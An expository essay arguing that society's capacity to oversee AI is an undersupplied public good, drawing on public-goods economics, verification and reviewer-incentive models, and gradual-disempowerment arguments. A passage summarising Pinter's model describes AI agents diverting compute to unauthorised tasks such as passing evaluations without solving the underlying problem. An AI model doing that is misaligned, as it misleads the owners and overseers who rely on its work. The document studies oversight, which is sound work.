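# Collective human oversight of AI as an undersupplied public good

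## Public goods, free-riding and society's capacity to oversee AI

A society's *oversight capacity* is its combined ability to understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems, steer them and correct them when they go wrong. Everyone benefits from that ability, including people who pay nothing towards it, much as everyone in a country benefits from national defence. Economists call such goods public goods, and their standard explanation since the 1950s for why markets supply too little of them is that each person does better by leaving the cost to others. If this explanation applies to AI oversight, no single person, firm or government may have enough reason to pay for as much of it as people would collectively want.

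### What oversight capacity consists of

The term "oversight capacity" comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which examines how human oversight inside AI companies changes as AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. The paper defines oversight capacity as the ability to achieve oversight, which includes understanding the research process and having the resources to control it, such as human labour and monitoring tools. The definition extends fairly easily to a whole society, where oversight capacity has four parts: knowledge, access to records, skilled people and the power to correct.

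Overseeing an AI system that a bank uses to grant or refuse loans takes knowledge, access, skilled people and authority. Knowledge means methods for telling whether the refusals follow applicants' ability to repay or something else, such as their neighbourhood. Access means that somebody outside the lending department can get at the logs, and skilled people have to read them. Then a regulator, a court or the bank's own board needs the authority to make the bank change the system and reopen the bad refusals. Each part is close to useless without the others. A university team with excellent methods and no logs can only guess, and a regulator with a huge number of logs and two analysts can check only a small share of them.

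Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, identify similar ingredients by studying single systems in high-risk settings such as radiology. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when the risks call for it. In their account, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation where another has lost control.

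Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation able to carry out checks may still forgo them because of cost or negligence. They are ultimately concerned with the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. A society could fund all four parts of oversight capacity generously and still have a wide gap. The public-good argument concerns funding, so it covers only some of the reasons oversight might fall short.

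### Public goods and the reasons for not paying

Paul Samuelson started the modern theory of public goods with "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), which dealt with goods that many people can consume at once. A Bruckner symphony is *non-rival* in this sense because Sally can enjoy it without leaving any less for Bob, whereas only one of them can eat a given grain of rice. Richard Musgrave introduced another criterion in 1959. A good is *non-excludable* when its supplier has no practicable way of keeping non-payers from benefiting, as with a streetlight that also shines for a neighbour who refused to contribute. Economists now usually reserve the term "public good" for goods with both properties, as Reiss (2021), the source of these examples, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

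A published finding about an AI system looks like a good candidate for a public good. Suppose researchers discover that a widely used diagnostic model misses a certain kind of haemorrhage. One hospital can use the finding without making it less available to others, and once it is published, nobody can easily restrict it to those who helped pay for the research. Other parts of oversight capacity are less public because, for example, an inspector can only be in one building at a time.

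An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as smoke from a factory or the pollination of an orchard by a neighbouring beekeeper's bees. Externalities make the *private return* on spending, which is what the payer gains, differ from the *social return*, which is what everyone together gains. Whoever pays for a public good creates a beneficial externality, but some beneficial externalities, such as the bees' pollination of the orchard, don't come from public goods.

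*Free-riding* means benefiting from a good while leaving others to provide it. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Cullity, 2025), people are tempted to free-ride when what each receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, when a contributor is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and when one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. They can reason that if the others contribute, the good will be provided anyway, and if the others don't, a single contribution won't be enough. When many people reason like this, they may all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. David Hume argued in 1739–40 that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that backing out ends the project, but a thousand people cannot, since each "seeks a pretext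 to free himself of the trouble and expense".

Reiss gives a numerical example with two people. A radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays for it alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they get no station. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though Cullity notes that not every free-rider problem is one. Someone may well find it worthwhile to join a local patrol where there are no police, but may prefer not to pay once millions of others support a police force.

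Free-riding can therefore leave a group with none of a good or too little of it. The second is likelier for AI oversight, since shared benchmarks and tools for examining models already exist. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shared benchmarks, software libraries and open models are free to use but remain expensive to provide, and the well-resourced organisations that use them most contribute least to their upkeep.

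### Samuelson's condition

How much of a public good should a society provide? With an ordinary good the test applies buyer by buyer, and a loaf is worth baking if one person values it at more than it costs. One unit of a non-rival good serves everybody at once, so the valuations add up. Under Samuelson's condition, a society should go on providing the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

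MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the value of one more unit to the first person, MB₂ is its value to the second, and so on for all n people. MC is the cost of producing that unit.

Suppose that an independent evaluation of a popular AI system costs $50,000 and is worth $20 to each of 10,000 people, or $200,000 in all. If everyone paid $5, everyone would be $15 better off. Yet nobody would buy it alone, because the buyer would spend $50,000 to get $20. Cowen makes the same point in *Public Goods* with a fireworks show that is worth ten dollars to each spectator. Few of them would pay that when they can watch from the backyard.

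The condition also determines how many evaluations to buy. If a second evaluation, which repeats the first with other methods, is worth $8 to each person and a third is worth $3, the second brings $80,000 of benefit and the third only $30,000. Each costs $50,000, so this society should buy two. Whether oversight is undersupplied therefore depends on whether the next unit is worth more than it costs. The sum must also include losses. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight can slow research or impose costs, and that people weigh these differently. If the evaluation costs the *operator* (the firm that develops the system or runs its activities with it) $30,000 in delay, the total benefit falls to $170,000.

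A collection among the 10,000 might still succeed. The evaluation is a *threshold good*, which exists only if total contributions reach a set amount, so somebody who knew the fund stood at $49,990 would gladly give the last ten dollars. But most people aren't in that position, and those who are seldom know it.

Worse, nobody can observe the $20 valuation. Samuelson saw that people can hide what a collective good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay. If the 10,000 people were asked for their valuations and billed accordingly, anyone who answered "nothing" would pay nothing. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* traces Samuelson's thinking on this through the 1950s. By 1955 Samuelson was writing of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the optimum, and he had no workable replacement. His theory gives a reason to expect too little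 AI oversight but no way to measure the shortfall, so any dollar figure for it rests on a guess about what people would pay if they were honest.

### AI that obeys its users and a society that loses its say

The value of oversight depends on what goes wrong without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the outcome could be unusually bleak even if no AI system turns on people. Its scenario arises from ordinary adoption, through a series of individually sensible decisions, whereas most accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve deliberate misuse or a system that abruptly seizes power.

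Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well. Part of the answer is explicit control, since people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. The larger part, they argue, is implicit, because none of these systems has been able to run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Ideas and customs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear along with those people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As a partial test of the last point, they cite rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

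AI that can replace human labour and judgement weakens all of these ties. Competition drives the replacement, since a firm that keeps strict human oversight risks losing business to one that gives it up, and states face similar pressure from rival states. As wages become less important, ordinary people can buy less, and production shifts towards whoever or whatever still has money. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits and on automated policing has less reason to please voters. Companies that gain economic power also use it to influence policy and culture. Remedies can backfire too. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, for example, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues see this process ending with humans unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps with human extinction.

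In their account, this drift can occur even when every AI system meets its specification. Aligning each system with its user, the aim of much safety research, would not prevent it.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded by this argument. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Cowen thought that humans will own the AI systems and so control them, and that a threat would have to come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act autonomously because that is more efficient, and that the argument never relied on collusion. He seems right about collusion, but Cowen's point about ownership is harder to dismiss, because owners who want to keep control may find ways to do so. Even then, influence would rest with the owners and not with everyone else. The larger uncertainty is how far AI will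 replace human work across the board. The conclusion depends heavily on that premise, which Kulveit and colleagues support with reasoning about incentives and historical parallels. They propose ways to measure disempowerment, such as tracking AI's share of GDP, but they do not show that it is under way.

### Each principal and the whole

Even if every AI system obeys its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, the systems' combined influence may not be under anyone's control. The public-good claim concerns oversight of that influence. If a retailer pays to check its own purchasing agent and finds it overpaying, the retailer keeps the savings. If it pays to find out how millions of such agents together affect prices, public debate or the law, everyone benefits from the knowledge and the retailer gets only a small share. Each principal therefore has good reason to fund control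 of its own AI but hardly any reason to fund control of AI systems collectively.

Let G be total spending on oversight of AI as a whole, and let b(G) be the benefit to each of n people, in dollars. A self-interested person stops contributing when the marginal benefit b′(G) falls to 1, because beyond that point another dollar would bring them less than a dollar of benefit. Samuelson's condition for efficient spending is n × b′(G) = 1, so spending should continue until the marginal benefit per person falls to 1/n. With 10,000 people, self-interested contributions stop when another dollar brings each person a dollar of benefit, but efficient spending continues until it brings each person only a hundredth of a cent. More spending by each principal on its own AI does not narrow this gap.

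Contributing to collective oversight sometimes means holding back. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limiting AI's role in critical decisions and markets, but concede that such limits sacrifice value and work much less well unless most countries adopt them. If one country forgoes the gains alone, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Cullity treats giving up resources and holding back as two forms of the same free-rider problem, so a treaty on limits and a fund for evaluators face a similar obstacle.

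Higher stakes do not remove the incentive to free-ride. If the evaluation were worth $2,000 to each person because it helped to avert a disaster on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues fear, its total value would be $20 million, but anyone who bought it alone would still lose $48,000. The public-good claim does not depend on their scenario, because the same problem arises when the evaluation gives each person $20 worth of protection from bad medical software.

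### How the claim could be wrong

AI oversight may be only partly a public good. Stephen Enke objected to Samuelson in 1955 that most of what governments supply doesn't fit the definition, because a person gets better service from a highway or a library when others stay away. Samuelson agreed, and called his model a polar case. James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, calls the orthodox definition "highly restrictive". Whether a good is public can also change. Reiss points out that radio broadcasts used to be a public good, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude non-payers. An evaluator who could keep results from leaking might sell them to the 10,000 people for $5 each and cover the cost. That would solve the funding problem, but it would exclude anyone who valued the results at only $3, even though serving them would cost nothing.

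Private incentives may be enough to supply a good even when it is entirely public. An operator that expected the evaluation to bring in $60,000 of extra sales would commission it, and everybody else would benefit for free. Free-riding would then not prevent the first evaluation, but it might prevent a second, because the operator might gain almost nothing from having its results confirmed.

The remaining possibility is that somebody large pays. In the example, anyone who collects a quarter of the total benefit breaks even. Governments are the traditional candidates. Adam Smith made it a duty of the state to maintain public works where "the profit could not repay the expense to any individual or small number", and John Stuart Mill argued that nobody would build lighthouses out of personal interest unless the state paid for them with a compulsory levy. But a government counts mainly the benefits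 to its own people, and findings about an AI system used worldwide also benefit people in other countries. If the 10,000 people are spread evenly over ten countries, each government sees $20,000 of benefit against a cost of $50,000, so none of them pays for the evaluation. If half of the people live in one country, its government sees $100,000 of benefit, which is enough to justify paying even though the other nine countries benefit for free.

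## Which parts of oversight capacity can be shared and which can be withheld

The public-good argument fits some parts of oversight capacity much better than others. Published findings are open to everyone, while an inspector's time is not. Other resources, such as a developer's logs, could serve many people at once, but their owner can withhold them.

Rivalry and excludability define four types of good, including public goods. *Club goods* are non-rival but excludable, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists streaming services, toll roads and cinemas as examples. Private goods, such as a loaf of bread, are both rival and excludable. A *common-pool resource*, such as fish in the high seas, is rival but open to all, so people tend to overuse it. Many goods, including the highways and libraries that Enke cited against Samuelson, are *congestible*, meaning they are non-rival only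 until they get crowded.

| Component | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations and benchmarks | Results are not, but test questions lose value once developers train on them | Not after publication | Public good |
| Incident records | No | Yes, until somebody discloses them | Club good, then public good |
| Access to models and logs | Partly, since each outside team takes up computing power and staff time | Yes | Congestible club good |
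| Expert reviewers' time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Skills spread through the workforce | Each worker's hours are, but general vigilance is not | Employers can reserve the hours but not the wider benefit | Private good with a beneficial externality |
| Public attention | Yes, since one scandal crowds out another | No | Common-pool resource |
| Legal power to correct | Protection is not, but enforcers' time is | Not within the country concerned | Congestible public good |

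These are judgements about typical cases, and legal power in particular depends on other components. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators can demand evaluations and disclosure but can't observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on leaderboards, incident reports and media coverage.

### Access as a club good

Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders often get only black-box access, so they can only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a more thorough assessment can also require training data, source code and logs. Developers have given deeper access to a few organisations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have tested Anthropic's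 and OpenAI's models before release, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with companies. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access to closed models, which would let them examine the models' internals.

Members of a club may not share oversight capacity equally. An international network of national AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. They conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't by itself bring authority over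 its design or the resources it needs.

A shortage of access has a different cause from a shortage of published findings. Nobody can free-ride on logs that a developer keeps private, and the developer could charge for access to them. If outsiders see too little, it is mostly because the developer prefers not to show more. Free-riding becomes possible when evaluators publish their findings, which everyone can then use.

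### Reviewers' time

Software companies provide some of the best evidence of what happens when AI produces more than people have time to check. Programmers submit code changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague normally reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one business-software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. Total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

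The company coped mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also included comments less often. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around 50%.

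The share of pull requests that got a written comment fell because the total grew faster than the number of commented reviews. If 39 of every 100 got a comment at first and 65 of every 310 did later, the number of commented reviews rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. Careful review apparently grew only as fast as the number of reviewers.

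It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues regard as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of the pull requests AI agents wrote in popular repositories had no recorded review, although maintainers may look at code without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI repositories belonging to 224 organisations, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage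 points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

It's unclear whether each piece of AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, though AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. There is better evidence that the volume of AI-written code adds to reviewers' workload.

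Reviewers' time is a private good, so anyone funding checks that mainly benefit others has to outbid companies that want the same limited pool of experts to check their own products.

### Benchmarks that wear out

The same scarcity affects benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers, buyers and regulators use to compare AI systems. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that benchmarks for the most capable systems are underfunded public goods. A question can distinguish between these systems only if it is near the limit of what they can do, because otherwise they all get it right or all get it wrong. A fixed benchmark therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction. Benchmarks also become less useful when their questions end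 up in training data, since a model may then be recalling the answers. Each replacement is more expensive than the last because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough.

The model behind the underfunding claim compares what society would spend with what a private producer would. Let B be the benchmark's validity, meaning how well it tells models apart, V(B) its value to society, I the investment in it and C(I) the cost of that investment. Society should invest until

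V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is the value of the extra validity that a little more investment buys, and the right side is what that investment costs. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Esposito and Zhang call α the *appropriability parameter* and assume it lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the producer stops spending when another dollar would still bring society about ten dollars of benefit. A lone buyer of the $50,000 evaluation would have an α of only 0.0001, because they would get $20 of its $200,000 in benefits.

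Once α is below 1, underinvestment follows automatically, so how much the argument tells us depends on the value of α. Esposito and Zhang don't measure it, and they list it among the open questions. Their data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't show whether society has too few of them. Some producers may also have more reason to spend than the basic model implies, because Esposito and Zhang argue that developers gain from shaping benchmarks to favour their own systems. That would increase spending, but on benchmarks skewed towards those systems.

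Benchmarks are also not fully non-rival, because developers who train on the published questions spoil the test for everyone else. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the benchmark works, including who governs it and when old questions are retired. The scores can still be public. Dave and colleagues explored secrecy in a simulated market with six developers and 51 groups of consumers. Withholding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

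### How credit ratings stopped being something investors paid for

Selling evaluation results to subscribers works only as long as the subscribers don't pass them on. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, may have run into this problem. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, explains that John Moody published the first publicly available bond ratings in 1909, and that he and his early competitors sold their ratings to investors in thick manuals. In the early 1970s the large agencies began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds instead.

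One explanation is that high-speed photocopiers were coming into wide use, and the agencies feared that investors would get copies from their friends. This is the textbook account of a club good becoming a public good, but White lists it as only one of four possible explanations and says that nobody has definitively established the reasons. A second is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made issuers willing to pay to reassure investors, although White points out that it should have made investors more willing to pay too. A third is that a 1936 decree barred American banks from holding bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative, so issuers needed good ratings to sell to banks, and the agencies may have been slow to realise that they could charge for them. The fourth is that either side of an information market can pay, as with newspapers funded by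 subscriptions, advertising or both, and the balance sometimes shifts for idiosyncratic reasons.

The regulatory explanation seems at least as strong as the photocopier explanation because it accounts for why issuers would pay. Photocopying explains only why investors might stop paying. Both explanations could be true.

Charging issuers kept the ratings business going without excluding readers, but it created a conflict of interest, since an agency might inflate a rating to keep a customer. White reports that concern for reputation apparently limited this for about three decades. There were thousands of issuers, so losing one hardly mattered, and ordinary bonds were transparent enough for others to spot an obviously wrong rating. AI has only a few leading developers, and outsiders can't easily check an evaluator's verdict on a model they can't inspect. These safeguards are therefore weaker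 for evaluators that take money from developers, as some do.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

So far the examples have assumed that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good can also depend on the smallest contribution (*weakest link*) or the largest (*best shot*). Varian illustrates this with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Contributions add up if a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined effort. If attackers will come over the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters, and if there are several walls, only the highest matters.

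The weakest-link case is the most hopeful. Suppose that n identical people each gain 1 if the defence holds and lose 1 for each unit of effort they make, and let P be the probability that it holds. When efforts add up, each person stops at P′ = 1, although Samuelson's condition for efficiency is n × P′ = 1. When only the minimum effort counts, raising it by one unit takes a unit of effort from everybody, so the efficient condition becomes n × P′ = n, or P′ = 1. Each person would also choose this level if the others matched them, because doing less would weaken the whole defence and leave them worse off. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones.

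But the good outcome isn't guaranteed, because if everyone expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is each person's best response. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when people know only their own costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

In best-shot cases everyone can wait for somebody else to do the job, and Hirshleifer concluded that this makes undersupply worse. In Varian's model, undersupply is the same as when efforts add up, because even then the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

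Incident records, workforce skills and ordinary hours of review mostly add up across contributors, so the usual prediction of undersupply applies to them. Public attention also adds up but may work like a threshold good, since politicians can ignore a complaint until enough people share it. Benchmarks and evaluation methods are closer to best-shot goods, whose value depends on the best single contribution. One excellent test for a dangerous capability serves everyone, and Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators can't replace a hundred highly expert ones. A good test may therefore exist only if a single funder gains enough to pay for it.

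Access resembles a weakest link when a single uninspected system could cause widespread harm. But Varian's result assumes that the contributors bear all the losses. Suppose that each of ten developers would lose 1 in a disaster and everyone else would lose 90 in total. Raising the minimum level of access by one unit costs the developers 10, so the efficient condition is 100 × P′ = 10, or P′ = 0.1. On their own, the developers would stop at P′ = 1. Legal power also resembles a weakest link if developers can move to the most lenient country, but it is a best shot if one country can force a developer to change its system everywhere.

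Because its components depend on one another, oversight capacity resembles a weakest-link good, limited by its least developed component. Separate funders can therefore get stuck at a low level of investment. A regulator has little reason to hire inspectors while developers keep their logs closed, and developers feel little pressure to open them while nobody is there to read them.

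## What operators gain and lose by letting outsiders check their AI systems

Operators largely control what outsiders can see of their AI systems, so oversight depends partly on whether operators benefit from being legible. *Legibility* is how well outsiders can understand and check an operation from the records and explanations available to them.

If a bank lets an outside auditor examine its lending system, the auditor may find faults that the bank's own staff missed, which means fewer bad loans. Customers may trust the bank more, and an insurer that can see how often the system fails may charge less to cover the losses. But the audit takes staff time and computing power, delays new versions of the system and may show a competitor how it works. It also creates evidence that a refused applicant could use in court.

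The bank's gains and losses don't match society's. If the audit uncovers discrimination, the refused applicants get their loans, other banks learn what to look for and regulators learn what to ask about. The bank gets little of this benefit. It also counts any compensation it has to pay as a loss, although for society that money only moves from the bank to the people it wronged.

### The decision to deploy without checking

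*Verification* means checking that an AI system did what was intended. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why firms may skip it by comparing two costs for every task. They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. In the simplified version of their model, the cost to automate task i is

a(i) = i / K

and the cost for a person to verify the result is

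h(i) = w × t(i) / S

K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge, w for the wage, S for the checker's experience and t(i) for the time until anyone knows whether the result was right. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may not prove good or bad for years. The checker is responsible for the outcome that whole time, so verification can be expensive even if reading the documents takes an hour.

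A firm automates task i when the cost of doing so, a(i), is less than w, the cost of human labour. It can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, h(i), is less than B. B is its *verification budget*, the most it will pay to have the task checked. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Some tasks are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm may well deploy AI there anyway, because it saves on wages whether or not anybody checks the work. This is privately rational if the firm expects to lose less from failures than it would spend on checking.

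More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task but not the cost of human checking. Checkers may even become less experienced if AI takes over the junior work where people gain experience. Hiring more experienced checkers may not reduce the cost either. If wages rise faster than experience, someone with twice the experience checks a result in half the time but charges more than twice as much an hour. Using AI as the checker is cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may share blind spots with the system it checks.

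Suppose a software company needs a change to its code. The numbers are illustrative. A programmer would charge $100 to write it, and an AI agent can do it for $2. One in every 100 of the agent's changes contains a security flaw that causes $10,000 of damage, of which the company bears $2,000 and the people whose data leaks bear $8,000. A reviewer who charges $60 would catch every flaw. For simplicity, assume the programmer never makes such mistakes.

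| Who does the work | Cost to the company | Expected cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| AI agent without review | $22 | $80 | $102 |
| AI agent with review | $62 | $0 | $62 |

The review saves the company an expected $20 and saves everyone together $100. Since it costs $60, the company skips it, even though an agent with review costs society far less than the alternatives. An agent without review is slightly worse for society than no agent. The company would pay for the review only if it bore more than 60% of the damage. If the agent made mistakes half as often, the review would be worth $50 to everyone together, and skipping it would be the right choice for society too, so unverified deployment is not always a sign of undersupply.

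The company would buy the review if customers could see which changes had passed it and paid $45 more for them, because the review would then bring in $65. Catalini and colleagues predict that buyers will pay more for work with a credible record of how it was made, though they offer no price data. Without such a record, buyers can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones, and the careless ones can charge less.

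Across all its tasks, the firm's best verification budget satisfies

C′(B) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(B)

The left side is the cost of raising the budget slightly. On the right, s′(B) is how much that increase adds to the verifiable share, L is the amount of AI labour the firm deploys, and τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want, from 0 to 1. ℓ is the firm's loss from harm caused by unchecked work, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. If ℓ is zero, the firm gains nothing from checking and spends as little as it can. Otherwise, it spends more when it deploys more AI and less when the AI is better aligned, because there is less to catch.

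Catalini and colleagues also call verification a public good, because one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that make checking easier for everyone. They conclude that verification is undersupplied whenever a firm bears only part of the social cost of failures, and they recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. Liability would fix the software company's decision, since the company would buy the review if it had to pay the full $10,000. Liability would do less to encourage firms to share knowledge. If the company's reviewers found a method that cut other firms' costs from $60 to $40, liability for its own flaws would not reward it for publishing the method.

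The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch several of its extensions. It also counts only verified AI work as productive, which seems too strong, since 99 out of 100 unreviewed changes in the example work. This makes their forecast of a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output and little real benefit, less convincing. But the basic reason for skipping checks doesn't depend on this assumption.

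### Paying people to watch a system that is almost always right

Verification requires paying experts for their time and giving them a reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this incentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, because when errors are rare, a reviewer can approve everything without looking and almost always be right. They call this result the human-AI contracting paradox.

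Suppose the company can't tell whether its reviewer examined a change, so it pays a bonus for each change that turns out to be sound. Examining a change costs the reviewer $60 of effort and raises the chance of the bonus from 99% to 100%. The bonus must be at least $6,000 to make this worthwhile, and the company pays it on practically every change. If the agent's error rate falls to one in 1,000, the minimum bonus rises to $60,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate.

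More complicated bonus schemes don't remove the problem, as long as pay depends only on accuracy. But the minimum that Yin and colleagues prove for schemes in general grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it is proportional to log(1/p), so it rises by only half when errors fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Their set-up also rules out fines. A company could create the same incentive without large bonuses by fining the reviewer $6,000 for each missed flaw, but few reviewers would accept such a contract.

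Planting errors is a more practical remedy. If the company secretly inserts a known flaw into 5% of changes and pays $1,200 for each one the reviewer corrects, examining a change earns an expected $60. Yin and colleagues show that the reviewer's effort then depends on the rate of planted errors and the size of the bonus, not on the AI's accuracy. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

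According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon found that organisations may rationally delay adopting better AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. Relying on AI alone adds to the temptation in the deployment model, since a more accurate agent reduces the company's benefit from each review and makes reviewers harder to motivate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent uncertain ones to people. This uses scarce attention sensibly, but nobody then looks for the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

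### Whether market prices keep AI agents in line

A company loses money when its AI agents do something other than the work it wants, so markets might restrain agents even without much checking. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines how far this goes. In the model, a company gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent can divert an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. It chooses b to maximise

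m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the company's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The term m is the fraction of profits that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. The owner cares only about profit but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

When agents divert a lot of capacity, companies have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely. Because that loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, a higher risk of it makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The model can therefore have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot.

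In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert. If all companies verify more and keep the same AI capacity, welfare need not rise. The extra useful AI raises demand for workers and hence wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Welfare can rise if companies together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification, because this reduces diversion and the risk of a common loss without sacrificing useful production. Companies need to coordinate this shift because each takes the common risk as given and ignores its own small effect on it. A subsidy for verification may therefore disappoint if companies go on buying as much AI capacity as before.

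It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. These values are guesses, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory. The conclusion that companies buy too much AI capacity also does not always hold. In an example with two industries, they buy too little in one of them.

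### Why silence might count as bad news

Good operators may open their systems to outside checks without coordination or compulsion. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers with good news have a reason to disclose it, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign. If they are right, competition alone could make AI systems much easier for outsiders to check.

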